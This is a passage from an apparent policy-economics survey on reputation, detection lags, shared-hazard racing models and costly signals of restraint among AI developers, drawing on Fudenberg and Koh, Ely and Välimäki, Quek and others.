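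A very short record may be enough to deter people from exploiting each other. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), each person interacts once when young and once when old, and the only record is whether they carry a stigma from their youth. Some people are always honest, while others weigh the gain from exploiting a partner now against the value of a clean record later. The threat of stigma can restrain this second group even though they never meet the same partner twice.

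Forgiving developers by clearing their records may destroy this incentive. Suppose half of 100 developers are careful and never get a bad record, while 30 of the 50 careless ones do. A developer with a clean record then has a 71% chance of being careful. If a regulator clears half of the bad records, that chance falls to 59%. A clean record becomes less valuable, and a careless developer is more likely to have one.

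Other evidence reveals a player's motives directly. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026) returns to the chain-store game and adds a public signal in each period about whether the chain enjoys fighting. These signals keep eroding the reputation that an ordinary chain builds by fighting, so it has less reason to fight than in Kreps and Wilson's version. Even a very patient chain with very many towns ahead of it can be sure of deterring entry only if the cost of fighting is below a certain threshold. Leaked messages showing that a developer's leaders worry about accidents could similarly weaken a pose of toughness, though they would not reveal how much the company was spending on safety.

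### When trying to look good does harm

In the cases so far, the wish for a good reputation has encouraged good behaviour for at least a while. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) construct a case in which this wish destroys all the value of the relationship. Their example is a car mechanic who wants to do honest work but fears looking like one who replaces engines unnecessarily.

An outside evaluator of AI models could face the same problem. Suppose half of all models need a long delay and the rest need only a small fix. An honest evaluator can tell which is which. A bad one always recommends the delay, because it sells the extra work. Each client hires an evaluator once and sees its past recommendations, but never learns whether they were right. Right advice is worth 1 to the client and wrong advice is worth −2, so the client wants advice that is right at least two thirds of the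 time.

If clients start out believing there is a 10% chance that the evaluator is bad, successive recommended delays raise that probability to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. A bad evaluator is right half the time, so clients stop hiring when the probability passes two thirds. At 64%, clients would stop hiring the evaluator after one more recommended delay, while recommending the small fix would prove it honest, because a bad evaluator never does so. A patient honest evaluator would therefore recommend the fix even for a model that needed the delay. Clients anticipate this and refuse to hire it at 64%. An evaluator at 47% is then in the same position, since one recommended delay would take it to 64%. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so clients refuse to hire the evaluator even at 10%, when it is probably honest and would like to give good advice.

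*When is Reputation Bad?* identifies two conditions behind this result. Clients must be free to stay away, and every action that would make them want to take part must have some chance of looking like a sign of a bad type. Rivals in a safety race cannot stay away from each other, so the problem is more likely to affect evaluators and their clients than the race. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives. A government that hired the same evaluator for years could accept some doubtful advice early on to learn whether to trust the evaluator.

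*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that giving clients a shorter record does not solve the problem, whatever the length. If clients see many recent periods, bad signals stop them from hiring, and the lack of hiring then discourages later clients. If they see only a few, the evaluator has no reason to distort its advice, but clients learn too little to change their decisions.

Reports of faults are easy to misread. Suppose a careful developer's models have two serious faults on average, and the developer finds and reports 80% of them. A careless developer's models have five on average, and it finds and reports 20%. The careful developer then reports an average of 1.6 faults per model and the careless one reports 1. If outsiders judge developers by the number of reported faults, they will prefer the careless one, and the careful one will have a reason to search less thoroughly.

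### Safety that builds up

The models above treat each round's effort separately, but much safety work has lasting effects. Test suites, secure computers and experienced staff remain useful for years. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013), in *Reputation for Quality*, model a firm whose quality depends on its past investment. The market sees neither, and the firm's reputation is the market's belief about its quality.

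A cut in safety spending is harder to notice when the effects of past spending last. Suppose a well-protected developer has a 1% chance of a visible accident per round and an unprotected one has a 5% chance. If the well-protected developer stops investing and its advantage shrinks by a tenth each round, it has about a 10% chance of an accident in the first five rounds, compared with 5% if it had kept investing and 23% if its protection had vanished immediately. Over those five rounds, it saves all the money it would have spent on safety, and its record usually stays clean.

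A firm's incentive to invest depends on what kind of news the market receives. Good news is an event, such as a breakthrough, that only a high-quality firm is likely to produce, while bad news is an event, such as a breakdown, that mostly happens to low-quality firms. Suppose a safe developer has a 20% chance each round of a success that proves it safe. Being safe then raises its expected reputation by 20% of the gap between its reputation without news and 100%. If instead an unsafe developer has a 20% chance each round of an accident that proves it unsafe, being safe protects 20% of the reputation a developer already has.

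| Reputation if no news arrives | Value of being safe when news is good | Value of being safe when news is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 90% | 2 points | 18 points |

This simple calculation ignores later rounds, but it agrees with Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's full model. When the market learns through good news, firms invest to improve a weak reputation and relax once it is strong, so reputations tend to converge. When the market learns through bad news, firms with good reputations keep investing to protect them, while firms with poor reputations stop investing. There are also many possible equilibria, which differ in how good a reputation has to be before it is worth protecting.

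A developer that has lost its reputation may therefore have little reason to become safer, because the market will take a long time to notice. Levine (2021) describes a similar trap, in which a player with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps that reputation. This is particularly worrying in a safety race, where the developer that rivals trust least may also have the least to gain from more safety work.

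### Learning from accidents that do not happen

Most evidence about safety is bad news, because when safety measures work, nothing happens. A clean record is reassuring only to the extent that a careless developer would probably have had an accident by now. The table shows how a 50% belief that a developer is careful rises as the developer goes without an accident. In both columns, a careless developer is five times as likely as a careful one to have an accident, but accidents are ten times rarer in the last column.

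| Rounds without an accident | Accident risk 1% if careful, 5% if careless | Accident risk 0.1% if careful, 0.5% if careless |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 51% |
| 50 | 89% | 55% |
| 100 | 98% | 60% |

Observers would need 72 clean rounds to become 95% sure in the first case and 734 in the second. At four rounds a year, that would take 18 years and more than 180 years, respectively. An accident is much stronger evidence than a clean round. In the first case, one accident cancels the effect of about 39 clean rounds. But careful developers can have accidents too, and if an accident is serious enough to end the race, the evidence comes too late to influence anyone's behaviour.

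Rare accidents are also a poor basis for punishment. If they are the only alarms, the condition at the start of this section requires a δ of at least 0.971 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. Even a perfectly patient developer would fail the stricter requirement if the race had a 1% chance of ending in each round. Sustaining restraint therefore requires evidence more frequent than accidents, such as audits or reports of near misses, although the examples above show that observers can misread both.

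Precautions make the evidence even scarcer. *Reputation without a Control Group* (Lashkery and Lukyanov, 2026) studies an adviser who warns that a project will be difficult. If a worker uses the standard method anyway, the project fails exactly when the warning was right, so the outcome shows whether the adviser was correct. If the worker heeds the warning and uses a more expensive method, the project succeeds either way, and observers learn about the adviser only from an occasional outside review.

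Suppose observers think there is a 50% chance that the adviser is able, and that able advisers give correct warnings 80% of the time and weak ones 40%. When a worker tries the standard method, the observers' estimate rises to 67% if the warning was correct and falls to 25% if it was not. If workers take precautions instead and reviewers examine one project in twenty, the estimate stays at 50% after each of the nineteen unexamined projects. A developer that delays a model because it might be dangerous is in a similar position. If it repairs the model before release and no accident follows, rivals cannot tell whether the delay prevented a disaster or was unnecessary.

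The adviser may even benefit from avoiding a revealing test. Workers who have learned the standard method from their predecessors are more willing to try it, and doing so tests the adviser. In the equilibrium that Lashkery and Lukyanov construct, an adviser whose reputation has just improved withholds the next project so that this practical knowledge dies out. The following worker then finds the standard method too costly and chooses the safe one. A weak adviser cannot avoid the test forever, because the occasional reviews eventually lead workers to try the standard method again, but this can take a long time.

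## Races with a shared disaster: detection lags and trust

In the chicken table, a developer that secretly presses on gains until its rival finds out. The table leaves out the chance that this developer's haste will cause a disaster that ends the race for everyone, including itself. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh added that risk in two models published in 2026. The risk changes how quickly rivals need to discover a breach, because a firm may hold back even when nobody is watching if racing is dangerous enough.

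### Developing faster than safety

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A *safety threshold*, the level of capability that safety research can currently handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, disaster strikes at a rate called the *hazard*. A hazard of 0.9 per unit of time means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

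A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns exp(α*A* − β*B*) per unit of time. Its profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate *r*. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

Suppose both firms start at the safety threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. A firm that paces develops at speed *g*, which keeps it at the threshold. If each firm had to choose once between pacing forever and racing forever, its payoff would be 1/(discount rate + hazard − growth rate of its profit). With α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 1/2, two pacing firms face no hazard and their profits grow at rate 0.5, so each gets 1/(3 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.4. The table gives the other payoffs.

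| Hazard | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.294 | 0.417 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.256 | 0.345 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.1 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.244 | 0.323 | Assurance |

Pacing together is better than racing together if the hazard exceeds the profit growth that pacing gives up, which is (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5 here. Racing against a rival that paces forever is profitable until the hazard reaches a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α, or 1 here. This cutoff is higher because a firm that speeds up alone keeps the whole benefit of its extra progress, while firms that speed up together lose some of that benefit to each other.

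Fudenberg and Koh show that the same two cutoffs divide the full game, in which each firm sees the other's capability and can respond at once. When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The firms prefer the race, so better monitoring would not help, even if pacing would make the public much safer. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Observation turns the prisoner's dilemma in the table's middle row into a coordination problem, because a firm that speeds up now expects its rival to do the same.

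Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing from every position is not. A leader whose rival always races would do better to pace for a while and resume racing later, because the leader alone determines the danger.

If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain, but they don't necessarily eliminate the racing equilibrium. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

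### What the leader gives up

Pacing requires a sacrifice when one firm is ahead. In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and the leader waits if that is worthwhile. Both then develop at the speed of safety.

Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Racing immediately is worth 0.345 to the leader per unit of its current profit. Slowing down until the follower catches up is worth 0.370 if both then pace, but only 0.340 if the follower keeps racing. The value of slowing down therefore depends on what the leader expects to happen after the follower catches up.

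With these numbers, the leader would give up its lead only if that lead is 0.29 or less. At a lead of 0.29, it earns about 2.4 times as much as the follower. A leader further ahead would keep its lead and accept the danger.

A pause can also come too late to be worthwhile. Two level firms that have passed the threshold remain in danger while they wait for safety to catch up, and their profits do not grow during the wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, waiting is worthwhile only if they are at most 0.06 above the threshold. Two racing firms cover that distance in 0.12 units of time, and beyond it, in the pacing equilibrium, both race forever.

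The threat that sustains pacing is more credible here than in chicken because the punisher starts behind the offender, and only the leader's capability counts toward the danger, so the punisher does not add to it by racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and both firms value pacing at least as much as racing, they can sustain permanent pacing by threatening to race forever after any departure. Sustaining pacing would be harder if every careless firm added its own danger.

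Firms can cooperate in ways that still risk disaster. If they are patient enough that *r* + λ is less than α, they can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. Each accepts some danger during its rival's turn in return for a turn of its own. Fudenberg and Koh find a limit on the danger under other conditions, including *g* above 1/2. A firm can pause and leave its rival in the lead, and the rival's caution protects both because the rival also wants to avoid disaster. This guarantees each firm a minimum payoff, which rules out equilibria with too high a probability of disaster.

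### Progress hidden until release

Now suppose each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time *L* before release. The rival learns about the model only at release, which is also when the model's profits and dangers begin. A firm can therefore race for *L* units of time before its rival notices. If the rival then races too, the first firm has a permanent lead of (1 − *g*)*L*.

With the values used above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the payoff from racing in secret is

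*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9.

The first term covers the period before the rival's response affects profits, and the second covers the period after. Both start from the release of the first model the firm developed at full speed, since nothing it does can change its earlier profits. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the firm is indifferent when e^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, which gives a critical lag *L*\* of about 0.61 units of time. With a longer lag, no pure-strategy equilibrium can sustain joint pacing.

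| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In the chicken table, a developer that was certain never to be caught would always cheat. When the disaster is shared, a firm that races in secret also endangers itself, so once the hazard reaches 1, it would pace even if its rival never found out. Detection matters only between the two cutoffs, where the firms want to pace together but each would gain by cheating unnoticed.

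However, secrecy does not remove the bad equilibrium in which both firms race. It exists for every detection lag and every hazard, because a firm that is level with its rival loses profit if it slows down alone, and the danger stays just as high while the rival keeps racing.

The length of the critical lag in months depends on the unit of time. If one unit is a year, 0.61 units is about seven months, but the example then implies a 59% chance of disaster per year above the threshold and an annual discount rate of 300%. If one unit is ten years, the lag is about six years, the hazard is 9% a year and the annual discount rate is 30%. Neither version is an estimate for real AI developers. The useful result is that the critical lag changes sharply with the hazard. When the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.7 per unit of time, firms need to discover a breach three times as fast.

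The temptation in the main example is also small. A firm that was never discovered would get 0.417, 4% more than from pacing. A modest extra disincentive, such as concern for the public harm that the model leaves out, would deter it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that unreleased models are harmless. If they were as hazardous as released ones, a cheating firm would face the danger immediately but still have to wait *L* for the extra profit, so its payoff would be *B*(*L*) multiplied by e^(−0.9*L*). This peaks at 0.345, when the lag is zero, so a firm would never gain from racing secretly in this example. The lag harms cooperation most when the danger comes mainly from use by customers, and least when a model could escape control inside the laboratory.

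Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms in their model can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example to an outside evaluator. A shorter detection lag never makes pacing harder to sustain in this model, where each firm knows exactly what its rival wants.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* removes that certainty about the rival and makes restraint permanent. Two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never resume, though it keeps earning from the technology it already has. The danger comes from developing new technology, not from using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Until then, both face the full danger.

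Profits take the same exponential form as before. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, a firm whose rival has stopped continues as long as the growth rate of its profit, α, exceeds the hazard, λ. If the hazard rises over time, both firms stop when it reaches α. Neither needs to fear being left behind, because its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue.

The firms stop later than they would like. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, each would be better off if both stopped when the hazard reached 0.25, but competition keeps them going until it reaches 0.5. If one firm stopped at 0.25, its rival would continue alone, and the firm that stopped could not threaten to start again.

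The rest of the analysis assumes that the hazard is constant and already above α, so the firms should stop at once. Fudenberg and Koh's example uses *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. These values break one of their stated conditions, that *r* exceed α − β, but the payoffs below remain finite because the hazard is high. Each firm gets 1/*r*, or 10 times its current profit, if both stop immediately, and 1/0.85, or about 1.18 times, if both race forever.

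### How fast news must travel

Suppose a firm stops racing and its rival finds out after a random delay. The *detection rate* ω is the probability per unit of time that the rival finds out, so the average delay is 1/ω. Until it finds out, the rival keeps racing, which erodes the stopped firm's profit and keeps both firms in danger. If the rival never found out, stopping would be worth 1/1.35, or 0.74, which is less than racing forever.

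A firm is willing to stop first, against a rational rival that races until it hears the news, if

ω > *r*α/(λ − α + β).

This minimum detection rate is 1/15 in the example, which means an average delay of 15 units of time. If detection is slower than this, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes. There is also an equilibrium in which both stop, but neither firm can bring it about by stopping first.

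The firm would accept a delay of 15 units because joint safety is worth more than eight times as much as racing. That delay seems very long when the chance of disaster is 63% in every unit, and the rival gets the news before a disaster in only one case out of sixteen.

The random delay also makes the requirement look easier to meet than it might be. With an average delay of 15 units, the news sometimes arrives almost immediately, and those cases provide nearly all the benefit. If the delay were always the same, it could be at most about 2.3 units. An inspection on a fixed date may therefore need to come much sooner than the model's average delay suggests.

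Above the minimum rate, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, but each would prefer the other to stop first. If ω is 1, a firm that stops first gets 4.7, while a firm whose rival has just stopped gets 6.9 by racing until it learns this and then stopping. The firms may therefore fight a war of attrition, even though each would get 10 if they stopped together.

Faster detection shortens this war, because the second firm keeps its advantage only until it hears the news. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected delay shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ω once detection is fast enough. In the example, however, their general guarantee of a quick stop applies only if ω is above about 18, which is 275 times the minimum rate. At a rate of 100, it limits the expected extra racing to 0.18 units of time. Between 1/15 and 18, the firms are sure to stop eventually if no disaster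 comes first, but the guarantee does not limit how long that takes.

### A rival that may never stop

Suppose each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. This is the tough type of the earlier sections, but here it gains nothing by frightening its rival. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust as the probability that a rival is rational divided by the probability that it never stops. Rational firms can coordinate in two ways.

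One option is for a firm to stop first and hope that its rival is rational and hears the news in time. If the rival never stops, the firm gets 0.74 instead of 1.18. The other option is for both firms to stop together at an agreed moment. Each must do so even though it will be tempted to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

At a detection rate of 0.5, the example has three zones of trust.

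| Probability that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Both firms race until disaster strikes |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms may stop together, or both may race |
| Above 17.4% | Stopping first is worthwhile, so two rational firms are less likely to race forever |

In the middle zone, firms would keep an agreement to stop together, but none would stop without one. In the top zone, a firm would stop first if it expected its rational rival to race until receiving news.

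The boundaries move when detection improves. The next table gives a firm's expected payoff from each plan when the odds of rationality are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The last two columns are for the case where a rational rival stops now.

| Detection rate | Race forever | Stop first | Stop together | Wait for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.88 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.07 | 1.51 | 1.65 |
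| 2 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.51 | 1.75 |

When proof arrives at a rate of 0.3, it takes so long that a firm does better to stop together with its rival than to wait. At a rate of 1, waiting is better, so each firm breaks the agreement to stop together. But proof still arrives too slowly for either to be willing to stop first, so both race until disaster. At a rate of 2, a firm would be willing to stop first.

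The exact turning points follow from how much a firm loses by each mistake. If its rival never stops, a firm is better off by 0.44 waiting for proof than stopping at once. If the rival is rational, waiting leaves the firm worse off by 5/(ω + 0.6), where ω is the detection rate, because the firm prolongs the danger until the news arrives. When the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, waiting becomes the better plan once 0.09 × 5/(ω + 0.6) falls below 0.44, which happens at a detection rate of about 0.43.

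A firm that stops first also risks losing 0.44, and it gains only if a rational rival hears the news in time. That gain is large enough to justify the risk only when the detection rate reaches about 1.79. Between the two rates, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A monitoring scheme that cut the average delay from three units of time to one would therefore remove the only way these firms could stop.

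An 8% chance that the rival is rational seems too low to call trust, and in this example faster detection does this kind of harm only when that chance is between about 7% and 12%. The range is low because racing is much worse than joint safety. If *r* is 0.5 and λ is 0.6 instead, joint safety is worth only 2, and the harmful range moves to between 65% and 78%. With a 70% chance, stopping together then fails once the detection rate reaches about 0.47, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only at about 1.32. So partial transparency can do harm even when firms mostly trust each other.

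Firms may keep racing even after the odds pass the upper boundary. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the probability of two rational firms racing forever is at most the square of the ratio of the boundary odds to the actual odds. At a detection rate of 2 and odds of 0.09, this limit is about 90%, and even immediate detection would lower it only to 30%. If each firm instead had an even chance of being rational, the limit at a detection rate of 2 would be below 1%. Once detection is reasonably fast, more trust can therefore lower the limit far more than faster detection can.

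### Why toughness brings no advantage

When choices are permanent, each firm in the *Racing to Ruin* example gets 10 if both stop, 1.67 if it races while its rival stops, 1.18 if both race, and 0.74 if it stops alone. The payoffs are ordered as in an assurance game, so a firm prefers to stop only if its rival stops. A firm with a reputation for never stopping would therefore get only 1.18, because its rival would race too.

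As in the RAND model of two countries, a game of chicken cannot arise in either of these models, because when two firms are level and one races, the other gives up profit by holding back without making anyone safer.

As in chicken, each developer wants its rival to stop first. But in chicken, the developer that holds out longer keeps pressing on and earns 4 in every later round. In *Racing to Ruin*, it stops as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped. Its advantage lasts only until then, so better detection can shorten the contest, whereas the war of attrition in chicken was long even though each side saw every move.

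The race could become a game of chicken again if a second firm close behind the leader added to the danger, as might happen with the misuse of widely available models. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if one firm then stopped, the race would become safer for the other, which might encourage it to race for longer.

### More rivals

Fudenberg and Koh's result for immediate detection and known rationality extends to any number of firms. The last firm still racing would stop, the one before it knows this, and so on back to the first. The extension is less reassuring when firms doubt each other's rationality or detection is delayed. With four rivals that each have a 90% chance of being rational, the chance that all four are is 66%, and one that never stops is enough to maintain the danger. If each rival hears the news separately and waits to hear it before stopping, the last of the four takes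 about twice as long on average to stop as a single rival would.

Adding firms can also widen the range of hazards in which pacing depends on detection. Suppose each additional rival in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* lowers a firm's profit in the same way as the first. The firms then lose more to each other in a joint race, so they start to prefer joint pacing at a lower hazard. But secret racing still stops being profitable at the same hazard, (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and *g* = 1/2, pacing depends on detection at hazards between 0.75 and 1 with two firms, and between 0.25 and 1 with four.

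The economist Li Gan models a race among three laboratories in which each one's research adds to the danger (Gan 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*). Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It counts only its own part of the losses its speed causes but gets the full benefit of its better chance of winning. In the model, the three race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three and maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%.

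If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so risk falls much less than under the common rule. Each laboratory also races harder when there are more of them, if the total danger at a given research share stays the same. Gan takes several inputs, including the 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the actual risk. The laboratories in his model choose their research shares only once, so they cannot punish a breach or reward restraint. This may make a voluntary slowdown look less effective than it would be among rivals that kept responding to each other.

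A model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, supports the concern about the number of firms. According to Gan's summary, when a fixed pool of industry resources is divided among more firms, more of it goes to speed.

Gan also considers an extreme form of transparency in which every laboratory publishes its research findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule. This differs from detection in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where a firm sees that its rival has advanced but cannot use what the rival discovered. In practice, laboratories would publish late and keep some findings private.

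### An uncertain danger

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms know the hazard and agree on it. In the hidden-progress example, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.6. The first would pace with a lag of up to 0.61 units of time, but the second would cheat if the lag exceeded 0.09. Monitoring must therefore be fast enough to deter the more sceptical firm. If that firm believed the hazard was 0.4, it would race even under perfect observation.

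Waiting may help firms learn about the danger. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two competitors that gain technical knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to build a technology now or wait until they understand it better. They can also build a less capable version that they understand well enough to use more safely. Waiting can therefore benefit a competitor whatever its rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, safety improves at the same speed whether the firms race or pause, so a pause gives them time but no additional safety research.

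In Gan's model, a year of safety work at the assumed rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. Some of this learning needs no dedicated computing power and continues when development pauses. If real safety work is even roughly as productive, fixed-speed models probably undervalue a pause.

The danger may also persist after everyone has stopped, for example because dangerous models remain in use. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms in *Racing to Ruin* would then respond to how fast the hazard was growing, not to how high it was, because the existing risk would leave them little to lose. They would stop only when the growth rate of profit fell to λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the increase in the hazard per unit of time. If the hazard grew by 20% per unit, this ratio could never exceed 0.2, so firms whose own progress raised their profits at a rate of 0.5 would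 never stop, however dangerous the technology became. Firms in the other model can avoid this because safety research eventually catches up.

### Doubt without a record

Neither model lets a firm build a reputation for restraint over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can pace for years, but everyone already knows its type (what it wants), so its record shows only whether it has kept to the agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms are unsure of each other's types, but a firm can show restraint only once, by stopping forever.

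Until a firm learns that its rival has stopped, the only evidence it can gather is the absence of such news. Suppose a firm initially puts the chance that its rival is rational at 50%, expects a rational rival to stop immediately, and keeps racing while it waits for news. At a detection rate of 1, three units of time without news lower its estimate to about 5%. Slow detection can therefore lead a firm to believe that its rival will probably never stop, even when the rival already has.

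Short, reversible pauses might let firms build trust before they risk a permanent stop. Suppose a rational rival always joins a brief pause and a reckless one joins half the time. Each pause that the rival joins doubles the odds that it is rational, so two pauses raise them from 0.09 to 0.36. This is above the 0.21 that a firm needs to stop first when the detection rate is 0.5. The calculation assumes that reckless rivals do not learn to join every pause in order to be trusted later. In the reputation models for the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary players cooperate for that reason.

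Fudenberg and Koh note that their results would change if firms could resume racing after stopping. The threat to resume could persuade firms to stop earlier than they do in *Racing to Ruin*, at the point that is best for both. A similar threat could also keep firms racing past the point at which they would give up if stopping were visible and permanent.

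## Signals and disclosures that can make restraint believable

Joining short pauses builds trust only if reckless developers do not learn to join them too. A *costly signal* avoids this problem because it is an action that a less restrained developer would lose too much by copying. An honest developer may lose nothing by taking it. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal's credibility depends on what a dishonest sender would lose by sending it.

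### When a signal separates

Suppose a developer is either restrained, with the payoffs of the assurance game, or unrestrained, with those of the prisoner's dilemma. Its rival will hold back if it thinks the developer is restrained, and otherwise both will press on. The rival's trust raises a restrained developer's payoff from 1 to 3, and raises the payoff from 1 to 4 for an unrestrained developer, which would press on while its rival held back. A signal therefore distinguishes the two types if sending it lowers a restrained developer's payoff by less than 2 and an unrestrained developer's by more than 3.

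Suppose a developer can signal restraint by letting outside evaluators test a model for two months before release. A restrained developer had planned most of this testing anyway, so the signal lowers its payoff by only 1. An unrestrained developer had planned none, so the signal would lower its payoff by 3.5. With the benefit of appearing restrained included, the restrained developer gains 1 overall by sending the signal, and the unrestrained one would lose 0.5 by copying it.

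Now suppose that pressing on alone is worth 10 instead of 4. The rival's trust is then worth 9 to an unrestrained developer, which will give up 3.5 to get it. Both types send the signal, so the rival learns nothing. Longer tests do not help if an unrestrained developer always loses 3.5 times as much from them as a restrained one. If the tests were long enough for the unrestrained developer to lose 9, the restrained one would lose about 2.6, which is more than the 2 it stands to gain.

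In general, a signal can separate the two types only if

(cost to the unrestrained) / (cost to the restrained) > (gain to the unrestrained) / (gain to the restrained).

With a cost ratio of 3.5, this fails once pressing on alone is worth 8 or more. The most useful signals are therefore those that place almost no burden on a careful developer, and they become less useful as the prize for winning rises.

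### Four ways to pay

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for a state's leaders to make their intentions believable. They can *sink costs* by spending money now, for example on mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes this as a distinction between signalling and commitment. Sinking costs shows what a leader already wants, while tying hands changes what the leader will want to do.

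Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two categories differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct affects that cost. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of signal. The examples for an AI developer are illustrations.

| Signal | When the developer pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
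| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a large testing laboratory |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Signing a ten-year contract with outside evaluators that it cannot cancel |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Agreeing to pay customers a penalty if it releases an untested model |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

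CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four categories to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), investment in test facilities (sunk costs), continuing verification and accounting for the chips in data centres (instalment costs), and investment in more interpretable models (reducible costs). Most real signals combine categories. For example, a testing laboratory costs money to build and then to run, and a developer that opens one with a public promise may also tie its hands.

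With the payoffs used above, a restrained developer will pay up to 2 for its rival's trust and an unrestrained one up to 3. If a sunk cost is the same for both types, any amount high enough to deter the unrestrained developer also deters the restrained one. An expensive laboratory is therefore little evidence of restraint unless it is worth more to a developer that intends to use it. Instalment costs have the same weakness, and rivals may also doubt that the developer will keep paying.

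A developer can tie its hands by promising to hold back and accepting a penalty if it breaks the promise. A restrained developer never pays the penalty. An unrestrained one gets 3 if it keeps the promise and 4 minus the penalty if it presses on alone, so any penalty above 1 makes it hold back too. The rival still does not know which type it faces, but it no longer needs to, because both types hold back. If pressing on alone is worth 10 instead of 4, the penalty has to be above 7. A deposit gives the same incentives, and nobody has to collect the money afterwards.

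Quek surveyed 1,707 American adults to test how people judge the four signals. Participants read that an imaginary country had threatened war over territory, and that its signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

| Signal | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
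| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when the country could recover it by keeping its word. A large cost helped for every type of cost except instalment costs, where the improvement over a costless signal was not statistically significant. The four costless signals meant much the same thing, yet their scores ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have influenced the answers. This makes comparisons within a row safer than comparisons between rows. Participants were also judging a threat to fight, and a promise to hold back may be harder to believe.

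### Why restraint is harder to signal than toughness

Yoder compares threats with promises of restraint and finds several obstacles that mainly affect the promises. One is that a state whose power is growing has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later, so its cooperation is poor evidence of its future conduct. A threat from the same state is better evidence, because a state willing to fight while weak will be even more willing once it is strong. Similarly, a developer that is catching up with the leader may support a slowdown because it benefits from one now.

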